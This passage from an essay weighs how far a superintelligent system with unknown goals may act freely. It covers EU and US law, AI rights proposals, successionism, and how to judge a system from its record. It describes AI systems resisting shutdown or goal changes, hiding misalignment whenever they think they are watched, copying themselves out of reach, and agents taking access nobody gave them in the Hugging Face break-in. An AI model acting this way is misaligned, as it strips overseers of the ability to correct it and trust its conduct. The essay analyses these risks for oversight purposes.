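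The proposal does not say who would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play. A standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027 may provide part of the answer. If it works, companies would at least have to convince one another. But the body would have no obvious authority over a company that refused to join, and its members would share an interest in standards they could meet.

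### What the law can forbid

The European Union requires the most of developers. Its AI Act places special duties on those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and they can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, set criteria for accepting risk and include a safety margin for what their tests might have missed. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the developer should halt deployment or recall the model if the risk is still unacceptable after further safeguards.

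This is close to the rule missing from the companies' own frameworks, but the code does not set the limit. Developers may express their estimates as probabilities or just in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A company could follow the procedure carefully and still accept a level of danger that most Europeans would reject.

The European Commission has been able to challenge such a decision since August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act. If its own evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require safeguards and, where necessary, restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could keep a superintelligence off the European market because the risk was too great.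 It would find it much harder to stop a company from training and using one only in California, even though doing so might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

American law leaves companies to judge whether to go ahead. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use internally, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also reward vague language, because the state can't punish a company for promising too little. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

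These laws do have an effect. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code. It covers released models and, in some cases, models the company uses only internally, where they might get around human oversight. Outsiders can now compare these commitments with what the company does.

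The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, adds little that anyone could enforce. It is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor might well have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But an auditor can only check a company against some standard, and the accord sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. An American developer that wanted to train a superintelligence with unknown goals could satisfy the accord and the Californian law by publishing its plan, following it and submitting to an audit.

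## Should a system with unknown goals be free to act on its own?

Most of these laws and policies govern whether a developer may train or release a system, but don't specify how freely the system may then act. That freedom matters most when nobody knows the system's goals, because restricting it is then the main way to limit the harm the system could do. The freedom has four main parts, and people can revoke some much more easily than others.

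| What the system gets | How people could take it back | What they could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and network access | Disconnect it | Messages it has sent, computers it has entered, and copies of itself that it has made elsewhere |
| Money and computing power | Freeze its accounts and switch off its machines | Whatever it has already spent or given away |
| The right to act without approval | Require approval again | Actions it has already taken, and the departure of staff who knew how to do the work |
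| Protection from being stopped or retrained | Change the law or break the promise | Possibly everything, if the system can by then defend itself |

People can withdraw a system's tools, money and autonomy only while they can still stop it, so protecting it from being stopped puts their control over all of these at risk. Network access is also risky, because disconnecting the system won't stop it if it has already copied itself to a computer that its developer does not control. Freedoms also become harder to withdraw as people come to rely on them. If a hospital has let a system run its wards for five years, it may no longer have human managers who could take over, even if it is legally free to go back to them.

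### How much of the benefit needs autonomy?

The practical case for giving a superintelligence a lot of freedom is that waiting for human approval would waste much of what it could do. Suppose a software project takes people 95 days of work and 5 days of waiting for approvals. A system that works a thousand times faster would finish the work in just over two hours, but the project would still take just over five days because of the approvals. Speed can also matter for safety. If a person has to approve every step of the defence against an automated cyberattack, the response will probably come too late.

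Autonomy adds much less when the work depends on slow physical processes. Suppose a new drug takes 45 months of design, 50 months of trials and 5 months of approvals. The same system would cut design to almost nothing and the total to about 55 months, and removing the approvals would save only 5 more. These figures are invented, but medical trials are slow, and the argument for accepting a high risk relies mainly on medicine. A superintelligence might find ways to replace some trials, and then approvals would matter more. People can also approve a class of actions in advance, such as blocking suspicious traffic on one network, and keep control over the rest.

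### Cooperation instead of control

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects in principle to controlling AI. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a speech in which he compared calls to pause AI, align it with people's goals or limit its computing power with attempts to control people, such as restrictions on speech. He thinks fear drives both. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he also warns that the authorities might abuse their power, and that central control could divide parties who are able to live together peacefully. If he is right, restricting AI could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent.

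Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 talk in which Sutton said that it might be right to treat some AI systems more as citizens than as tools. He thought it would be unethical to treat powerful ones as slaves. He did not want to free every machine, and excluded systems such as self-driving vehicles.

Sutton's concern about authorities is reasonable, and Bostrom shares it. But a company can refuse to give its own system a bank account without setting up a world government or censoring anybody. Cooperation between people also depends on conditions that might not hold for a superintelligence. People have similar needs and roughly similar strength, and courts can usually deal with those who cheat. Even under these conditions, Sutton admits, people are often bad at cooperating. As for slavery, if a system can suffer, confining it might well wrong it. But that is at least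 as good a reason not to build the system until somebody knows whether it can suffer as it is to free it.

### AI as humanity's successor

Sutton also believes that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably succeed present-day humanity. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He encourages people to welcome this succession, which he sees as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe. He says people can choose to think of AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

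Others share some of this outlook, often called successionism. The podcast The Trajectory has a series called The Worthy Successor about which futures humanity should and should not strive for. Its makers expect advanced AI and the merging of humans with machines to expand life radically beyond humanity.

Even if Sutton could show that succession is inevitable, that would be a weak reason to hand over power now. An inevitable event can still happen too early or go badly, and he accepts that some kinds of succession would be worse than others. Not everyone in the industry agrees about inevitability, either. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta has urged companies to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is coming and that the only question is how to develop it safely.

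Patel accepted Sutton's four reasons but pointed out that kinship is not enough. He said we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation of humans would be Nazis, and that a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s would still have had reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world anyway and that its present state is "pretty bad", but he agreed that change should be voluntary. Giving a superintelligence wide latitude today would not meet that condition, because hardly anyone has agreed to it.

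Unknown goals are a problem even for someone who would gladly see AI replace us. That person must have some idea of what would make a successor worth having, such as happiness, curiosity or kindness. A system with unknown goals might have none of these, and might spend its existence on something of no value to anyone.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) assume that a capable AI system will have goals that differ from ours, not that it will be kind or deserve to succeed us, and ask how the law could stop this difference from leading to war. Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals match the developer's by 40% and a replacement's might match by 80%, the developer has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. A system that expects this has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in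 which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals.

They describe the conflict as a game in which each side either ignores the other or attacks it. An "attack" is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so an ordinary shutdown counts as a human attack.

| | Humans ignore the AI | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
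| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, humans 0 | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. Like the race between companies, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

A simple right not to be deleted is not a reliable solution either. Suppose people kept the system working for them but treated it well enough to give it 1,500, leaving themselves 3,500. The system would obey, since rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the system the 1,000 it needs would leave people with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would have by leaving it alone. People would also be tempted to break the promise, because everything they give the system comes out of their own share.

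Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. A system could, for example, give people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Both sides gain from such trades, and a war would end them. Suppose that lasting trade raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side. Each side would then do better to stay peaceful if the other does, but would still do better to attack if the other attacks. By the payoffs above, each side should cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will too. If peace were worth 10,000, a chance of one in six would be enough. Because cooperation depends on trust, Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. Giving up some of the profit from weak systems would show stronger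 ones that people mean to cooperate.

The proposal applies mainly to systems of roughly human ability, though Salib and Goldstein interpret that broadly. If a system could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and needed nothing from people, giving it rights would make no difference, and "we are dead either way". They argue that many superintelligent systems would not be in that position. A system might be better than people at maintaining computers but still pay them to do it, because its own time was worth more elsewhere. They accept that this arrangement could fail if the system ran short of something people need to live, such as energy.

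Peace might also leave people with very little. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each would expect to end up with 40%. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more than 40%. But suppose the system had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources. The system would then expect to get 94% by fighting, and apart from any gains from trade, people could keep at most 6% by agreement. They would survive but lose control of most of their future.

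Salib and Goldstein also worry that a moderately strong system might use its rights to get rich, then use the money to become strong enough to attack without losing much. To prevent this, they would forbid systems from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much closer it brought the system to being ungovernable, even if it had done no harm yet. People could also prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt the AI much more than it hurt humans.

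They are less worried that people could never withdraw the rights. They expect that if an AI tried to take over and failed, people would unite against it and override its rights. But the rights are meant to reassure the AI, and they do so less if people can override them. Rights that people would cancel only after an attack could still reward peaceful behaviour, as citizens' rights do. However, a frightened public might not wait for proof of an attack, and a system that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. Their expectation also assumes that the first takeover attempt fails.

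None of this is an argument for building such a system. Salib and Goldstein write that a law against creating dangerous misaligned systems might be wise if feasible, and ask what to do if developers create them anyway.

### Can safety work backfire?

Restricting a system might also do harm by making people trust it too much. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's *AI Safety* gives the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. You should refuse, because the chalk would let her climb higher, and a fall from there would kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

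Their argument about AI has the same structure. Sooner or later there will be a serious failure, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The more powerful AI is when it first fails this way, the worse they expect the result to be. Safety measures postpone that failure until AI is more powerful. People should not do what they expect will make things worse, so they should not provide the safety measures.

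The three philosophers doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and reliability gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas doing damage takes no precision. AI could help with safety, but even a brief lapse could be disastrous if the system was powerful enough. These are good reasons not to count on perfect safety, but they do not make failure certain.

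The argument also depends on the early, smaller failure preventing the later one. Suppose that without some safety measure, an early accident is certain and has a 30% chance of leading people to stop for good or fix the problem. Otherwise, they carry on and face a 20% risk of extinction. The overall risk is 0.7 × 20%, or 14%. The measure prevents the early accident, but it also lowers the later risk. If that risk falls from 20% to 10%, the measure is clearly worthwhile, but if it falls only to 18%, the measure has made extinction more likely.

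A safety measure therefore has to reduce the final risk by a larger percentage than the chance that an early accident would have ended the danger. So far that chance looks small. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its work for weeks and then continued. But nobody died in that incident, and a deadly one might change more minds.

Some safety measures also differ from chalk because they don't help the climber get higher. A commenter on a LessWrong page about *AI Safety* objects that the example doesn't fit a pause, which is the main measure campaigners propose. A pause is like telling the climber to come down, and tightly limiting a system's freedom to act is like keeping her near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and limits on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. The argument works best against measures that make a system look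 safe enough to deserve more freedom without changing its goals, such as training a model until it no longer cheats where anyone can see.

### Why many different goals lead to resistance

Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. A system whose goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and it can't prove any if somebody switches it off. So we can predict some of a capable system's behavior without knowing its goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and Haggstrom credits its early development to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom.

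A simple model shows when a system would have reason to resist correction. Let W be the value, by the system's own standards, of pursuing its goal unhindered, and C the value of accepting correction. Let p be the chance that resistance succeeds, and suppose that failed resistance is worth nothing to the system. It does better by resisting when

p · W > C, which means p > C / W.

Suppose a system values successful resistance at W = 100, cooperation at C = 30, and failed resistance at 0. It does better by cooperating while p, its chance of success, is below 30%, and by resisting once p is higher. Giving the system more freedom to act raises p. Salib and Goldstein hope that rights will raise C, but money and property would also raise p, and nobody can say whether C or p would grow faster without knowing the system's goal.

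Not every goal creates a conflict. A system whose only goal was to do what its overseers wanted would lose little by accepting correction, so C would be close to W. A system with one small task that it could finish in an afternoon would also have little reason to resist. Dario Amodei is sceptical of the general argument for another reason. In an essay that Haggstrom discusses, he writes that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about them turn out to be wrong. Haggstrom replies that nobody denied that there are complications, and that Amodei should explain concretely why they would work in humanity's favour.

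Amodei is right that the theory cannot prove that a particular system will seek power. But the Hugging Face break-in showed that a system does not need a grand ambition to seek access that nobody has given it. If the theory is even roughly right, good behaviour under tight restrictions is also poor evidence of what a system will do with more freedom. In the example, the system behaves perfectly at a 29% chance of success and rebels at 31%. Developers would see no gradual decline in its behaviour before it rebelled, and by then they might be unable to take back the last freedom they had granted. Haggstrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence might well hide its misalignment or its intelligence.

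### What a clean record is worth

Employers give people more responsibility after years of good work, and developers might do the same with AI. But as the bookkeeping example showed, we can't learn about a system's goals from its record if good and bad goals would both produce that record. In practice, some systems with bad goals would probably slip up and reveal them, so a clean record is some evidence of good goals, though it is unclear how much.

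Suppose a developer starts with three possibilities. There is an 80% chance that the system has good goals and never misbehaves. There is a 10% chance that it has bad goals and is careless, misbehaving in 1% of its tasks. And there is a 10% chance that it has bad goals and is patient, behaving perfectly whenever it thinks somebody is watching. If it always realises that it is being watched, then by Bayes' rule, the chance that it has bad goals after n clean tasks is

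(0.1 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.1).

The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer can sometimes fool the patient system into thinking nobody is watching, so that it misbehaves in 0.5% of tasks.

| Clean tasks | Chance of bad goals if the patient system is never fooled | Chance of bad goals if it is sometimes fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 14.6% | 10.8% |
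| 300 | 11.6% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 11.1% | 0.08% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.1% | Practically zero |

If the patient system can always detect when somebody is watching, the record soon rules out the careless one, and after that more clean tasks add no information, so a million are no better than a thousand. The remaining 11.1% comes almost entirely from the developer's initial guess about patient systems, which no amount of observed good behaviour can correct.

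Occasional surprise inspections work far better, but only if they really surprise the system. If it slipped up once in 100,000 tasks, a thousand clean tasks would leave the chance of bad goals at 11.0%. Since newer models recognise tests more readily, the same number of clean tasks may be weaker evidence with each generation. The last column also assumes that the system would misbehave as soon as it thought nobody was watching, but a very patient one might wait until it had enough freedom to succeed.

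### Letting latitude grow with evidence

Developers can give a system a little freedom to act on its own, see what it does, and give it more as they learn more about its goals. They should require more evidence before granting a freedom that could lead to more damage or that they could not take back.

Suppose the developer can't reduce the chance that the system has bad goals below 11%. The developer might still let it book a company's travel with a budget of $10,000 a day. If the system could lose that money but do no other harm, the expected loss would be at most about $1,100 a day, and the time saved might easily be worth more. But an 11% chance would be far too high if the system were also protected from shutdown, because people might then lose everything if its goals were bad.

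A developer that gives a superintelligence wide freedom to act removes the barriers that its safety case would otherwise depend on, so the developer would have to show that the system was trustworthy. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper on how developers might show that advanced AI systems are safe, also considers relying on what a credible AI adviser says. But current systems are far from credible enough, and people would first have to know that the adviser was honest.

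A careful developer would make most of the system's freedoms temporary. A grant of computing power that expires every week unless somebody renews it is safer than one that lasts until somebody objects, because it ends even if people are distracted or disagree. The developer should also restrict a new version until it has a good record of its own, since retraining may have changed its goals. And it should not give a thousand copies the freedom that one copy's record justifies, because they may all fail in the same way and could help one another.

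The developer could also give the system reasons to cooperate that do not make it stronger. For example, the developer might promise to keep a copy of any system it retires, which would give the system more reason to accept correction without improving its chances of resisting. Salib and Goldstein doubt that such promises are enough on their own, but this one would be easy to keep.

Competition will make this gradual approach harder to maintain. Small steps can also add up to a large one that nobody chose, especially if each makes people more dependent on the system. So a developer should occasionally switch the system off and work without it for a while, to check that it can still withdraw the freedom it has granted.

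Good behaviour alone may never justify protecting a system from being stopped or retrained. Developers would need much more direct evidence of its goals, perhaps from reliable ways of reading its internals. Withholding that protection from a system with good goals would have drawbacks, because people might wrongly interrupt useful work or retrain the system badly. But such a system could still do most of its work, and it could understand why people who cannot yet verify its goals want to remain able to stop it.
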